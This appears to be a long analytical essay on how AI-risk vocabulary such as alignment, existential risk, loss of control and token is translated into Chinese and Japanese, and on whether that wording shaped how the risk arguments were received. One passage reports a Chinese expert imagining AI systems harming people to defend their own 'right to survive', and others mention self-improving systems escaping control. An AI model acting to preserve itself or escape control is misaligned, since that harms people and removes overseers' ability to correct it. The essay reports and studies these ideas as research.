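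China's closest equivalent to an AI safety institute is a network that was active by 2025. Its Chinese name pairs 安全 (ānquán, "safety" or "security") with 发展 (fāzhǎn, "development"): 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 (Zhōngguó réngōng zhìnéng fāzhǎn yǔ ānquán yánjiū wǎngluò, "China AI development and safety research network"). Development comes first in the Chinese name and safety comes first in the English abbreviation, CnAISDA, so domestic and foreign readers can each find their own priority listed first.

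### Control and safety in Japanese

Japanese has no ordinary word 失控, so writers can't copy the Chinese term and choose among several others. Judging by their everyday use, these terms vary a good deal in their connotations.

| Japanese term | Literal sense | What it suggests without a definition |
|---|---|---|
| 制御不能 (seigyo funō) | "control impossible" | An aircraft or reactor that no longer responds |
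| 制御喪失 (seigyo sōshitsu) | "control loss" | A heading in an accident report |
| コントロールの喪失 (kontorōru no sōshitsu) | "loss of control", with the English word | Somebody has lost a power they once had |
| 暴走 (bōsō) | "run wild" | A speeding car, or a robot in a film |

制御不能 describes the state of the machine and doesn't imply that anyone ever controlled it. 喪失 ("loss") implies that someone did, because people use it for things they once had, such as memory or confidence. The two terms that contain 喪失 are therefore closer to the English and more easily cover cases where people gradually give control away. 制御 (seigyo) is an engineer's word for control, used in factories and power stations. コントロール is broader and more casual. People use it for managing their weight or feelings, and baseball commentators use it for a pitcher's accuracy.

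暴走 is the closest to 失控 in everyday force, and "AIの暴走" (AI no bōsō, "AI running wild") is easy to understand in a headline. But it suggests sudden, violent behaviour even more strongly than 失控 does. Motorcycle gangs, for example, are called 暴走族 (bōsōzoku, "run-wild tribe"). The word hardly fits a system that quietly behaves well until nobody can stop it, or an economy in which people have stopped checking the machines' decisions.

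Japanese has separate words for safety and security, while Chinese uses 安全 for both. The Japanese word 安全 (anzen), written with the same characters, mainly means safety from accidents, as in 交通安全 (kōtsū anzen, "traffic safety"). Computer security is セキュリティ (sekyuriti), from the English, and national security is 安全保障 (anzen hoshō, "safety guarantee"). A Japanese translator of a Chinese document therefore has to choose between safety and security, as an English translator does. Keeping the characters 安全 will make Chinese policy on spies and chips sound as if it were about workplace safety.

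Japan's government named its institute AIセーフティ・インスティテュート (AI sēfuti insutityūto), the English "AI Safety Institute" written in katakana, instead of using 安全. The name matches those the British and American institutes had when Japan founded its own in February 2024, and it avoids the association of 安全 with helmets and road crossings. It is easier to understand than アライメント (araimento, "alignment"), because most Japanese people know the English word "safety". But the katakana suggests a special, imported kind of safety, which the institute then has to explain.

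## How a translation becomes the standard one

对齐 (duìqí, "line up evenly") seems to have become the Chinese word for "alignment" because researchers kept using it. By the summer of 2022 it was common enough to appear in a reference list for translators. Ben Murphy, who leads translation at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, pairs AI对齐 with "AI alignment" in his *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*, which helps English speakers read Chinese technical and policy documents. He last changed the entry on 7 July 2022, nearly five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He marks some of his English translations as tentative, but he left this one without comment.

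Newcomers then learned the word from surveys of the field. *Large Language Model Alignment* (Xiong, 2023), a Chinese overview from Tianjin University, uses 对齐 in its title and keywords. Xiong also describes the problem as a gap between 智 (zhì, "intelligence"), which language models are gaining quickly, and 善 (shàn, "goodness"), where research lags behind. 善 is easier to grasp than 对齐, but Xiong uses it to explain value alignment, not to name it. When Ji and colleagues wrote their survey for the same annual conference a year later, a different word would have made readers wonder whether the subject was different too. Book publishers had the same reason to follow the researchers, and the Chinese edition of Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* has 对齐 on its cover.

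The Chinese terms for "existential risk" haven't converged in this way. One likely reason is that philosophers, officials, computer scientists and campaigners all write about it, and they don't all read the same surveys.

### Todd's case for waiting

If the first translation to spread is poor, people may be unable to replace it. Benjamin Todd made this argument in *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018). He thought most translation of effective altruist material should wait, and that translations into Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic should wait longest.

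His first reason was "lock in". Websites and press articles stay online for years, and people seldom revise a first impression. His organisation, 80,000 Hours, had become known for "earning to give", or taking a well-paid job in order to donate. Many people still thought this was its main advice even after it had repeatedly said otherwise. In China, he added, there was also a risk of government censorship.

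His second reason was that translators lose or add nuance. An early Chinese name for effective altruism was 有效利他主义 (yǒuxiào lìtā zhǔyì, "effective benefit-others-ism"). Todd objected that its word for altruism implied a great deal of self-sacrifice, that the phrase sounded obviously foreign, and that it resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. The resemblance comes from translating each part accurately, including "-ism" as 主义. English speakers hardly notice the ending of "altruism", but 主义 is also a word meaning "doctrine", and it appears in 社会主义 (shèhuì zhǔyì, "socialism") and 资本主义 (zīběn zhǔyì, "capitalism"). Todd had a similar worry about a term for existential risk that looks like the title of a zombie game.

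Third, the English texts were out of date. William MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* focuses on charity and global health, but by 2018 Todd thought careers, policy and global catastrophic risks mattered more. A translator working from the book would give new readers the old emphasis and miss a chance to start afresh.

Todd thought publicity was a poor way to spread complicated ideas. As an illustration, he supposed that a committed person might put in ten times the effort of a casual supporter and use it ten times as well, and so achieve a hundred times as much. He therefore preferred a few well-informed people to a large audience. He wanted organisers to begin with private conversations and build a community of about 100 people, on whom they could test written material before publishing any. He also wanted new texts instead of translations. A Chinese author might start from the ancient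 philosopher Mozi's idea of 兼爱 (jiān'ài, "universal concern") where an English author would quote Peter Singer.

### Publicity or translation?

In the comments, David Moss replied that most of this was a case against mass publicity, not translation. Organisers of small groups had told him they wanted something to read together in their own language and had no plan to broadcast it. He saw the complaint about *Doing Good Better* as a reason to translate something newer. Moss also argued that Todd's concern for accuracy favoured translation, since groups that write their own introductions may stray further from the original ideas than groups with a decent translation.

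Moss doubted that lock-in affects small groups much, because readers who learn an outdated view from one book can learn a newer one from the next. Moss also argued that if the ideas will need revising again in a few years, waiting for a final version means waiting indefinitely. Todd admitted he had combined two issues, but said that in practice people who translate a book also promote it. He said he did want translations once a group of native speakers could improve them.

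Experience in Germany partly supported both of them. An organiser who had worked there and in Switzerland agreed strongly with Todd. Journalists kept asking about charitable donations, and many articles quoted Singer's views on infanticide. But the organiser also said that the two introductory books had appeared in German, while most of the more advanced material existed only in English. The first impression may have lasted partly because so little else was available in German.

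A Chinese commenter living in the West broadly agreed with Todd's argument but pointed out a problem with private conversations. About ten years earlier, the commenter's missionary friends had said that Chinese police monitored their meetings with local people and limited them to fewer than 20 people. If officials treated effective altruists the same way, a published book might attract less suspicion than personal recruitment.

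Todd's examples of lock-in are mostly about messages, and single words don't always get locked in the same way. English-speaking researchers replaced "friendly AI" with "alignment" while the field was still small. In Taiwan, 人工智慧 (réngōng zhìhuì, "artificial wisdom") has outlasted complaints like Huang's because engineers, journalists and schools all use it. So Todd is probably right about terms that have reached the general public, but a few writers can still change a term that only specialists know.

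### What publishers and funders did

People didn't wait. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* came out in Chinese in 2020, two years after Todd's post. Books were one of the formats Todd preferred, because they give an author room to define terms and correct misunderstandings.

Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, went further and advertised for translators in August 2022, in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. The post describes a translator as a miniature copy of the author, who can reproduce the best pieces without having to be one of the best writers. Like Todd, Open Philanthropy considered some languages risky for political reasons, but it put Japanese with French and Spanish among those that needn't wait. By then Todd thought he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, and that the movement was in a better position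 to expand.

The programme made about 40 grants totalling around $950,000. Open Philanthropy ended it in that form in November 2023, because its small team could no longer manage many part-time projects, and invited applications from people who would hire and supervise full-time translators. By April 2025 Open Philanthropy put its total for translation projects at about $1,766,000. The list of 15 languages the recipients worked in includes Japanese, Russian and Arabic but not Chinese. Todd had wanted to leave all four until last, while one commenter had suggested Mandarin because of its number of speakers and China's importance to AI risk.

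Grants for Japanese translation, including one to the group EA Japan, have not produced a standard vocabulary, and "existential risk" still has at least six Japanese translations. Funding can produce more translated text, but each translator may choose a different word unless someone gives them all the same glossary.

It is hard to say whether early translation did the harm that Todd feared. One commenter proposed withholding funding from some randomly chosen languages for a year or two and comparing the results. The post's author rejected this because too much would be lost by waiting, there were too few languages, and they differed in too many other ways. Without such a comparison, the German organiser's account, though only one person's, is better evidence than anything in the grant totals.

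### Two glossaries instead of one

American and Chinese security experts have taken a different approach to translation, recording their disagreements over terms without resolving them. Teams from Brookings and Tsinghua CISS, which have held an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security since 2019, decided they needed a glossary to understand each other. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* describes their first attempt, at a meeting in Munich in February 2024, where they discussed six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality". They compared the definitions their governments' agencies had published instead of looking for a minimal definition both sides could accept.

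The two sides turned to AI risk a year later. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), they met in Munich on 13 and 14 February 2025, proposed 20 terms for exchange, and each defined nine of them. Brookings (2024) first published the American team's glossary in August 2024. The glossary gained nine terms in March 2025 and one more in January 2026. Li Qiang's study of 失控 (shīkòng, "out of control") is part of the Chinese side of the project.

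The American entry for "existential risk" shows why the exercise is useful even between English speakers, because it is very different from Ord's definition, which is about humanity's long-term potential. The entry covers the risk of an event that would permanently harm at least 20 per cent of the world's population, or make at least half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable, even if only for a time. The entry for "catastrophic risk" applies the same thresholds to a single nation.

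| Event | Existential catastrophe for Ord? | Within the American glossary's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Yes | Yes |
| A nuclear war kills 99 per cent of people and the survivors rebuild civilisation | No | Yes |
| Half of the world's infrastructure fails for a month | No | Yes |
| A permanent world dictatorship | Yes | Only if living under it counts as permanent harm |

Even a perfect Chinese translation of "existential risk" could mislead a negotiator who learned the term from Toby Ord, if the text uses it in a different sense. A written definition prevents this misunderstanding, and the 20 per cent threshold means the same in any language.

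American and Chinese experts define "loss of control" differently. In the American glossary, it is a situation in which people can't direct or oversee an AI system. Li Qiang also includes cases where a system merely fails to do what people intended. If diplomats agreed to report every "loss of control" to each other but each side used its own definition, the Chinese might report a malfunction that the Americans wouldn't think worth mentioning. The Americans' silence could then look like concealment. Diplomats who have both definitions can see that they need to specify which incidents they mean.

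Negotiators can also agree on an action without agreeing on a word. Before the American glossary appeared, the two teams had accepted that humans, not AI systems, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. They could do this without settling what "control" means in every other setting.

Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who takes part in the dialogue, told an audience in Washington that the aim goes beyond agreement: "It's about understanding why we define things differently." That aim is easy to misreport, and the China Daily article that quotes her, Yifan Xu's *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (2025), calls the result a "shared glossary" that provides a common framework.

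Parallel definitions have limits. Neither team speaks for its government, and Brookings warns that its definitions are not official. Each team's entries still need translation, and the English version of Li Qiang's study contains several slips. A treaty would also have to impose the same duty on both sides, so its drafters would eventually have to choose common wording, though they would know from the parallel definitions which words to avoid.

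### How "token" became 词元

The Chinese government can act much faster when it wants a particular word. One example is "token", the unit in which a language model processes text, often a word or part of one. Chinese programmers had mostly used the English word, and the existing translations came from other fields. Liu Zongzhi (2026), in *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译* ("Cíyuán" chéngwéi Token de Zhōngwén fānyì, "词元 becomes the Chinese translation of 'token'"), lists two. 代币 (dàibì, "substitute coin") is a cryptocurrency token, and 令牌 (lìngpái, "command tablet") is a token that proves a computer user's authority.

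In March 2026 Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, used 词元 (cíyuán, "word" + "basic unit") for "token" at the China Development Forum in Beijing. China Daily announced that this was now the official translation in *Token中文名定了:词元* (2026) (Token Zhōngwén míng dìng le: cíyuán, "Token's Chinese name is settled: 词元"). The Communist Party's main newspaper adopted it at once. Wang Yunshan (2026), in *我国日均词元调用量突破140万亿* (Wǒguó rìjūn cíyuán diàoyòngliàng tūpò 140 wànyì, "China's average daily token use passes 140 trillion"), puts "Token" in brackets after the first 词元 in the text and uses 词元 alone after that.

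Officials cared about this word because companies charge by the token. Daily use in China had risen from 100 billion tokens at the start of 2024 to more than 140 trillion, and Liu Liehong described the token as a "settlement unit" linking technology with commercial demand. The reporter Liu Zongzhi connects 元 with the *Book of Changes*, where it means an origin. 元 is also the word for the yuan, China's currency, which suits something that people buy in bulk. 词 means "word", which makes the official translation narrower than the concept, since models also turn pictures and sounds into tokens.

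Liu Zongzhi compares the choice with an older one between two Chinese names for the telephone, 德律风 (délǜfēng), which imitates the English sound, and 电话 (diànhuà, "electric speech"). Speakers once used both, but 电话 became standard. This is a counterexample to lock-in, because speakers abandoned an established name for one they preferred.

By August, the choice of word had become political. People's Daily Online warned in a commentary against letting others define core concepts, the news agency 香港中通社 (Xiānggǎng Zhōngtōngshè) reported in *中國官媒：用“Token”還是“詞元”事關科技話語權* (2026) (Zhōngguó guānméi: yòng "Token" háishì "cíyuán" shìguān kējì huàyǔquán, "Chinese state media: 'Token' or 词元 is a matter of who sets the terms in technology"). The commentary accepted English terms in international research but called for standard Chinese ones in schools, policy and the media at home. The same argument could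 easily apply to AI risk terms, most of which come from English.

Officials approved 词元 and fixed it as the term for state documents, but others still use the English "Token" as well. *读懂年度词汇“Token”蕴含的创新情怀* (Dúdǒng niándù cíhuì "Token" yùnhán de chuàngxīn qínghuái, "Understanding the innovative spirit of the word of the year, 'Token'"), a 2026 article in 北京青年报 (Běijīng Qīngnián Bào, "Beijing Youth Daily"), reports that the Youdao dictionary made "Token" its word of 2026 after 17.32 million searches. In the same season, 词元 came first in a language magazine's list of the year's popular expressions. Beijing's city government has a plan for the 词元 economy, while the newspaper writes that universities give their students free "Token".

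### Has the state ruled on 对齐?

The body responsible for scientific vocabulary is 全国科学技术名词审定委员会 (Quánguó kēxué jìshù míngcí shěndìng wěiyuánhuì, "national committee for approving scientific and technical terms"). Normally, a subcommittee of specialists chooses a translation for a new term and, with the committee's approval, releases it for trial use. After public feedback, the subcommittee reviews the term and the committee publishes the final version.

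The committee sometimes chooses a transliteration over a calque. In 2017 astronomers detected the first known object from outside the solar system and gave it a Hawaiian name, 'Oumuamua. The astronomy subcommittee considered translations by meaning, such as 远方客 (yuǎnfāng kè, "guest from afar"), but released 奥陌陌 (Àomòmò), which imitates the sound with characters that suggest something mysterious and unfamiliar.

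Chinese publishers have a reason to follow the committee, because it helped draft one of their industry's standards, *学术出版规范 科学技术名词* (Xuéshù chūbǎn guīfàn: kēxué jìshù míngcí, "Academic publishing specification: terms in sciences and technologies"). The standard took effect in January 2015 and has a chapter on the use of variant names. The "T" in its number, CY/T 119, means that it is recommended, not mandatory.

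The committee does not appear to have ruled on 对齐 so far. In November 2026 it published 28 volumes with 59,575 terms, most of them medical. One volume, on automation, has 5,660 entries and a part on pattern recognition and AI, according to Sun (2026), *全国科技名词委集中发布28部规范名词* (Quánguó kējì míngcíwěi jízhōng fābù 28 bù guīfàn míngcí, "Terminology committee publishes 28 volumes of standard terms"). 对齐 would most likely be in the automation volume, but the press reports don't mention it. The committee also named the year's leading research terms in 18 fields. They include 词元, 智能体编程 (zhìnéngtǐ biānchéng, "agent programming") and 低空安全 (dīkōng ānquán, "low-altitude safety" or "security"), according to Gao (2026), *全国科技名词委2026年收录近6万条科技名词* (Quánguó kējì míngcíwěi 2026 nián shōulù jìn 6 wàn tiáo kējì míngcí, "Terminology committee records nearly 60,000 terms in 2026").

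If the committee takes up "alignment", it will probably approve 对齐, since researchers already agree on it. A ruling would matter more for "existential risk", where the choice between 生存 (shēngcún, "survival") and 存在 (cúnzài, "existence") is still open. But the specialists on an AI subcommittee might not be the people who have thought most about that choice. Taiwan has a similar system, in which the National Academy for Educational Research appoints a standing committee for each academic field, with eight to fourteen reviewers who need a degree or long experience in that field. It has a similar weakness, because the reviewers know what a term means to engineers, but a sociologist like Huang may notice before they do what it suggests to everyone else.

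### Machine translation

Machine translation could make a common translation even more common. A system learns from existing translations, so it will tend to translate "alignment" as 对齐, and its output may later become training text for other systems. Human translators already reuse existing translations in a similar way. For one Chinese AI model with no official English name, Murphy's glossary takes the name from "search hits online". Once other translators copy that name from the glossary, a guess by a few early writers can look like settled usage.

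The effect should be largest for "existential risk", which has several established Chinese translations. A system has to choose one, and readers who see only that choice won't know about the others. This is a prediction based on how the systems learn. To test it fairly, researchers could give several systems the same sentences, some about extinction and some about a permanent dictatorship, and check whether the Chinese or Japanese term changes with the context.

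The available practical evidence is about translation quality and comes from Russian. A commenter on *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*, who was organising translations into Russian, wrote that Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80 per cent of the translators who submitted a test passage. The commenter also found that most people don't notice when a fluent translation differs in meaning from the original. This was one project's experience several years ago, and language models have improved a great deal since, but readers can miss errors in a fluent machine translation as easily as in a human one. For example, someone who reads 存在风险 ("existential risk") as "there is a risk" in a fluent Chinese paragraph has no reason to check the English.

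Language models also make a less common term easier to use. An editor can give a model a glossary and tell it to write 生存性风险 (shēngcúnxìng fēngxiǎn, "survival-type risk") throughout a book, with a definition at the first mention. Open Philanthropy's translators would have needed months of correspondence to be that consistent.

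## Whether the wording changed how the argument was received

A consistent vocabulary makes an argument easier to find and repeat, but a better word wouldn't necessarily have persuaded more people. To say that the wording mattered is to say that more people, or different people, would have accepted that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe if Chinese or Japanese writers had chosen a different term at the start and everything else had stayed the same.

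The choice of term may change who takes an interest in the argument without changing how many people do. A term built on 存在 (cúnzài, "existence") might interest philosophers, and one built on 失控 (shīkòng, "out of control") might interest regulators. People can also understand an argument without believing it, or believe it without wanting the government to act. Someone who reads 灭绝风险 (mièjué fēngxiǎn, "extinction risk") knows immediately what the danger is supposed to be but may still find the idea absurd.

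No published experiment seems to have varied the Chinese or Japanese translation of any of the four terms. The best evidence would come from giving randomly chosen groups the same text with different terms in it. Without such an experiment, the case has to rest on weaker evidence. Cases where the same people met the argument under two names would also help. Counts of a term over time are weaker evidence, because interest in a subject can spread its vocabulary as easily as the vocabulary can spread interest.

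Japanese researchers borrowed the sound of "alignment", while Chinese researchers used a word that means something in Chinese. But a difference in public worry between the two countries couldn't be attributed to vocabulary, because they also differ in their AI companies, regulations and politics. It would be much more informative to compare Japanese readers who see 存亡リスク (sonbō risuku, "survival-or-destruction risk") with those who see 絶滅リスク (zetsumetsu risuku, "extinction risk").

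### Two words that spread

One argument that wording mattered is that two everyday Chinese words caught on. 对齐 (duìqí, "line up evenly") became the ordinary word for alignment among Chinese engineers, and 失控 (shīkòng, "loss of control") entered government guidance. Readers can picture both, whereas "existential risk" never acquired one standard Chinese translation.

But 对齐 came with a method, so the word can spread without the argument. A company that trains a chatbot to follow instructions is doing 对齐 whether or not anyone there has thought about superintelligence. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a critical review of three scientists' views, describes a framework from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory that sorts safety techniques into three layers. The two higher layers are for intervening in a system and for getting it to reflect on its values. The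 lowest, "approximate alignment", includes routine fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which an engineer can do without having an opinion about human extinction.

The review also describes a case in which the word may have affected someone's thinking. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, has speculated that fully aligning language models with people would require giving them 自我意识 (zìwǒ yìshí, "self-awareness"). He thought this unnecessary, because machine intelligence needn't be the same as ours. His answer makes most sense if he took alignment to mean making machines resemble people, which is an easy misreading of 对齐. If so, the word may have led a leading scientist to set the field's goal aside. This is only weak evidence, though, because English speakers can misread "aligned with humans" in the same way.

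失控 has a longer official record. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea in policy to 2021, when ethical norms from the Ministry of Science and Technology called for AI to remain under human control. TC260's frameworks have mentioned losing control of AI since 2024. In July 2025 Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that self-improving systems could escape control, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on a Shanghai conference. China's AI regulator has flagged the same danger, according to a September 2026 headline in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

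The broad meaning of 失控 probably helped the argument. Officials who would hesitate to endorse a prediction of human extinction can use such an everyday word about machines. Scientists can use the same idea to present a distant worry as a current one. At a conference in 2022, Zhang Bo said people had expected to lose control of robots only when the machines approached human intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines' intelligence was "so rudimentary". He was referring to neural networks that nobody can fully predict and to the fraud that deepfakes make possible.

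The word 失控 ("loss of control") can't explain why officials began to write more about the danger, because it was just as available in 2017 as in 2024. Their attention rose after AI systems had improved and Chinese experts had joined international meetings on the danger. The word may still explain why officials expressed their concern as they did.

There is not enough evidence to say that officials avoided 生存风险 (shēngcún fēngxiǎn, "survival risk") because it sounded alarming or foreign. That would require a count across many official documents, and none is available. Even a careful count would miss the passages that come closest to existential risk, because the frameworks mention threats to human 生存 ("survival") without using the full compound.

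### What three search terms can miss

A well-known comparison of Chinese and American statements has the same weakness. In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) studied how experts in the two countries describe the most extreme dangers from AI. For China, they started by searching for 通用人工智能 (tōngyòng réngōng zhìnéng, "general-purpose artificial intelligence"), the most common Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people in every area. Those searches led them to further keywords, of which they name 生存风险 and 对齐. They prioritized statements by officials, senior academics and people likely to advise the government. Durgin, who is fluent in Chinese, translated the statements that had no English version.

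One comparison of Chinese and American concerns about AI found that experts in both countries worried about AGI, runaway self-improvement and systems escaping control. In China, an "influential minority" of scholars had spoken of existential risk. The comparison quotes the network-security specialist Fang Binxing, who imagined AI systems harming people to defend their own "right to survive". Chinese officials also worried about AI producing content that violates socialist values, a concern with no American equivalent.

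The search method is more likely to find writers who already use the international vocabulary. A writer who uses 通用人工智能 has probably read some of the same material as someone who uses 对齐, so each new keyword finds much the same group. Chinese writers outside that group expressed similar fears in phrases that contain none of the three search terms. In 2017 the magazine 科技导报 (Kējì Dǎobào, "Science and Technology Review") reported a debate about whether AI would 威胁人类 (wēixié rénlèi, "threaten humanity"). Wang Yanyu (2020), a historian of science, wrote about 强人工智能风险 (qiáng réngōng zhìnéng fēngxiǎn, "strong-AI risk"). Weng Chunlu (2025), a doctoral student at the Central Party School, asked how China could avoid the AI equivalent of a 切尔诺贝利事故 (Qiè'ěrnuòbèilì shìgù, "Chernobyl accident").

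An exact search for 生存风险 would miss *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Yao and Zhang, 2024), which uses 生存性风险 (shēngcúnxìng fēngxiǎn, "survival-type risk"), with an extra character in the middle. A search for the first keyword, 通用人工智能, would still find the paper because the term appears in its abstract. The abstract of *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) contains none of the three keywords. It translates AGI as 强人工智能 (qiáng réngōng zhìnéng, "strong AI") and calls the danger 重大安全风险 (zhòngdà ānquán fēngxiǎn, "major safety risk" or "major security risk"). Wasil and Durgin quote a paper by Peking University computer scientists that may well be this one, so they probably didn't rely on keywords alone.

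A search for translations of "existential risk" can also return false matches. In May 2023 the AI researcher Zeng Yi told the newspaper 文汇报 (Wénhuì Bào, "Wenhui Daily") why he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models (Shen 2023). He said the models were developing so fast that potential risks could become 实存风险 (shícún fēngxiǎn) within weeks. 实存 is written with the same characters as 実存 (jitsuzon), the Japanese existentialist term for existence, and a hasty translator might render the phrase as "existential risks". But Zeng contrasts it with 潜在风险 (qiánzài fēngxiǎn, "latent risk"), so he most likely meant risks that actually exist.

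Counting uses of 安全 (ānquán, "safety" or "security") causes a larger overcount, because a rise in official uses could come from concern about superintelligence, from censorship, or from both. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) doubts the growing Western belief that Chinese and Western views of AI safety are converging.

Wasil and Durgin call their method subjective and don't claim to have measured how common any view is. Their comparison shows that influential people in both countries have voiced these worries. Using their keywords to measure a trend could give very misleading results. Suppose 100 Chinese experts express the same fear in each of two years, but the number who call it 生存风险 rises from 10 to 30. The keyword count would triple even though nobody had become more worried.

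A better study would begin with a random sample of Chinese texts about the future of AI. Readers would first mark the texts that argue that AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity, whatever words they use, and then record the terms in them. This would show what share of these texts a search for each term would find, and whether that share changes over time.

### What the surveys asked

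Surveys of Chinese respondents seem to conflict on existential risk. For *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) collected 1,032 valid answers between May and July 2021, mostly from young and middle-aged people who studied or worked in AI, along with people from other fields. They shared the questionnaire partly through the messaging app WeChat. They defined strong AI as including both human-level AI and superintelligence, and 68 per cent of respondents said it posed an existential risk.

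Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities from 18 to 20 April 2024. The students were recruited through each university's private online forum, called 树洞 (shùdòng, "tree hole"), and paid between 3 and 20 yuan. Of those surveyed, 17 per cent were concerned that AI might threaten the human race and 64 per cent were not.

| Survey | What the question asked, in English | Result |
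|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Sun, 2021 | Whether strong AI poses "existential risks to human" | 68.41 per cent said yes |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | How worried people are that AI "could eventually pose a threat to the human race" | 17.32 per cent agreed, 63.71 per cent disagreed |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | The most likely causes of human extinction | Misaligned AI came last |
| Corvino and Li, 2024 | The most concerning risks from AI | "Existential risk" came second in first-choice votes |

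The 51-point gap doesn't prove that "existential risk" frightens people more than "a threat to the human race", because the surveys differed in other ways. Zeng and Sun asked people to assume a machine at least as capable as a human being, while the students asked about AI in general. A person can consistently believe that superintelligence would be dangerous and that nobody will build it. The surveys also had different samples and answer options, and they were nearly three years apart, with ChatGPT released in between.

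The student survey comes closer to a useful test, because the same people answered questions about "extinction" and "existential risk". AI came last among possible causes of extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when students chose the AI risk that concerned them most, "existential risk" came second, after surveillance. It came third when Corvino and Li combined all the rankings. The difference can't be attributed to wording, because the first question compared AI with other dangers such as nuclear war, while the second compared existential risk with other AI risks such as misinformation and inequality. A student could think AI less likely than nuclear war to cause extinction and still consider extinction one of the worst things AI might do.

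The English reports don't show whether respondents read a word for survival, existence or extinction. Zeng and Sun write both "existential risks" and "a risk to human existence" for the same result. In the online forum version of *Survey*, the heading over the 17 per cent figure uses "human extinction", but the text below it refers to AI threatening "the existence of the human race". These phrases may translate one Chinese expression or several. Researchers who publish a survey in translation should print the original question beside each result, because a difference of one word could matter here.

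Corvino and Li couldn't translate "transformative AI" literally, so they used 前沿人工智能 (qiányán réngōng zhìnéng, "frontier AI"). They tried to phrase each question so that a person would give the same answer in either language, but the survey didn't test whether they succeeded. They also warn that students at two elite universities can't represent China, and that people under an authoritarian government may be careful about what they say in a survey.

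When Zeng and Sun asked respondents to describe in their own words what risks strong AI would pose, people mentioned the destruction of humanity, but also machines "controlling, enslaving, and ruling humans", and "machine tyranny". Some Chinese respondents had therefore already thought of futures in which people survive under permanent domination, even though 生存风险, a translation of "existential risk", describes such futures poorly.

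In English, too, answers depend on the question. In one large survey of AI researchers, about 38 to 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who objected that respondents to some questions were told to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Zeng and Sun's question includes a similar assumption.

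### Researchers who read English

Many of the Chinese scientists who warn about AI learned the argument without relying on a Chinese term. According to Logogram, younger researchers in particular follow the debate on X and other international platforms. Huang Tiejun, a former president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), wrote about a machine "superbrain" in a 2015 article that ended with a line from Alan Turing. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues, which Huang co-wrote, divides the sources of danger much as earlier Western work did.

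*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Its co-authors included Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua. Tsinghua then published a Chinese translation with 极端风险 (jíduān fēngxiǎn, "extreme risk") in the title. That phrase may have influenced other Chinese readers, but it can't have persuaded these three, because they had already signed the English version.

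They also change vocabulary with their audience. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zeng warning the UN Security Council about the extinction of humankind, but in the Shanghai newspaper he spoke of potential risks and said that governing AI was no longer optional. He wanted stronger precautions in both places, so his choice of words seems to have depended on where he was speaking, not on how worried he was.

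This explanation works best for scientists. It doesn't cover local officials, journalists or members of the public who read only Chinese, because they depend on what the bilingual experts choose to pass on, and a poor translation could still mislead them. But many Chinese people heard the argument in plain language before any term for it was common. In April 2017, Stephen Hawking told a Beijing technology conference by video that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, a claim that needs no technical vocabulary in either language.

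### Manageable risks and economic growth

Officials may have taken up 失控 because it describes a problem they can work on. An agency can require an off switch, a test or an incident report, but it has no obvious first step against an "existential risk". 失控 loses much of its appeal when it refers to a remote danger. In a report described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank accepts that people might lose control of AGI but ranks this as a medium-to-low priority because it considers the danger unlikely in the near term. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a report on standards for AI agents that likewise concentrates on data leaks and unauthorized tool use.

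Ordinary people have similar preferences, and not only in China. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that respondents worried more about immediate harms than about AI threatening humanity. *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (Zeng and others, International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, 2023) collected 566 survey answers by 4 April 2023, within a week of the open letter. Respondents objected to stopping work on AI but were willing to hear about its dangers. About 33 per cent supported a six-month pause of some kind and 30 per cent thought it wouldn't work, but 91 per cent wanted compulsory rules on ethics, safety and governance for large models that serve the public. Even among people who built such models, 81 per cent favoured the rules.

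The other strong explanation is that the government needed its AI industry to support economic development, which a more accurate translation of "existential risk" wouldn't have changed. China softened its 2023 draft regulation on generative AI, which Singer and colleagues connect with the wish to revive the economy after the pandemic. They note that the final text gave equal weight to development and 安全. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* summarises the AI article added to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, which puts support for research, data and computing power before ethics and monitoring. A January 2026 report by CAICT, the government think tank, says industry needs a 安全内核 (ānquán nèihé, "safety core") inside its 发展飞轮 (fāzhǎn fēilún, "development flywheel"). Sheehan and Singer judge that China gives more weight to opportunity than to risk in both rhetoric and practice.

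### Institutions, money and optimism

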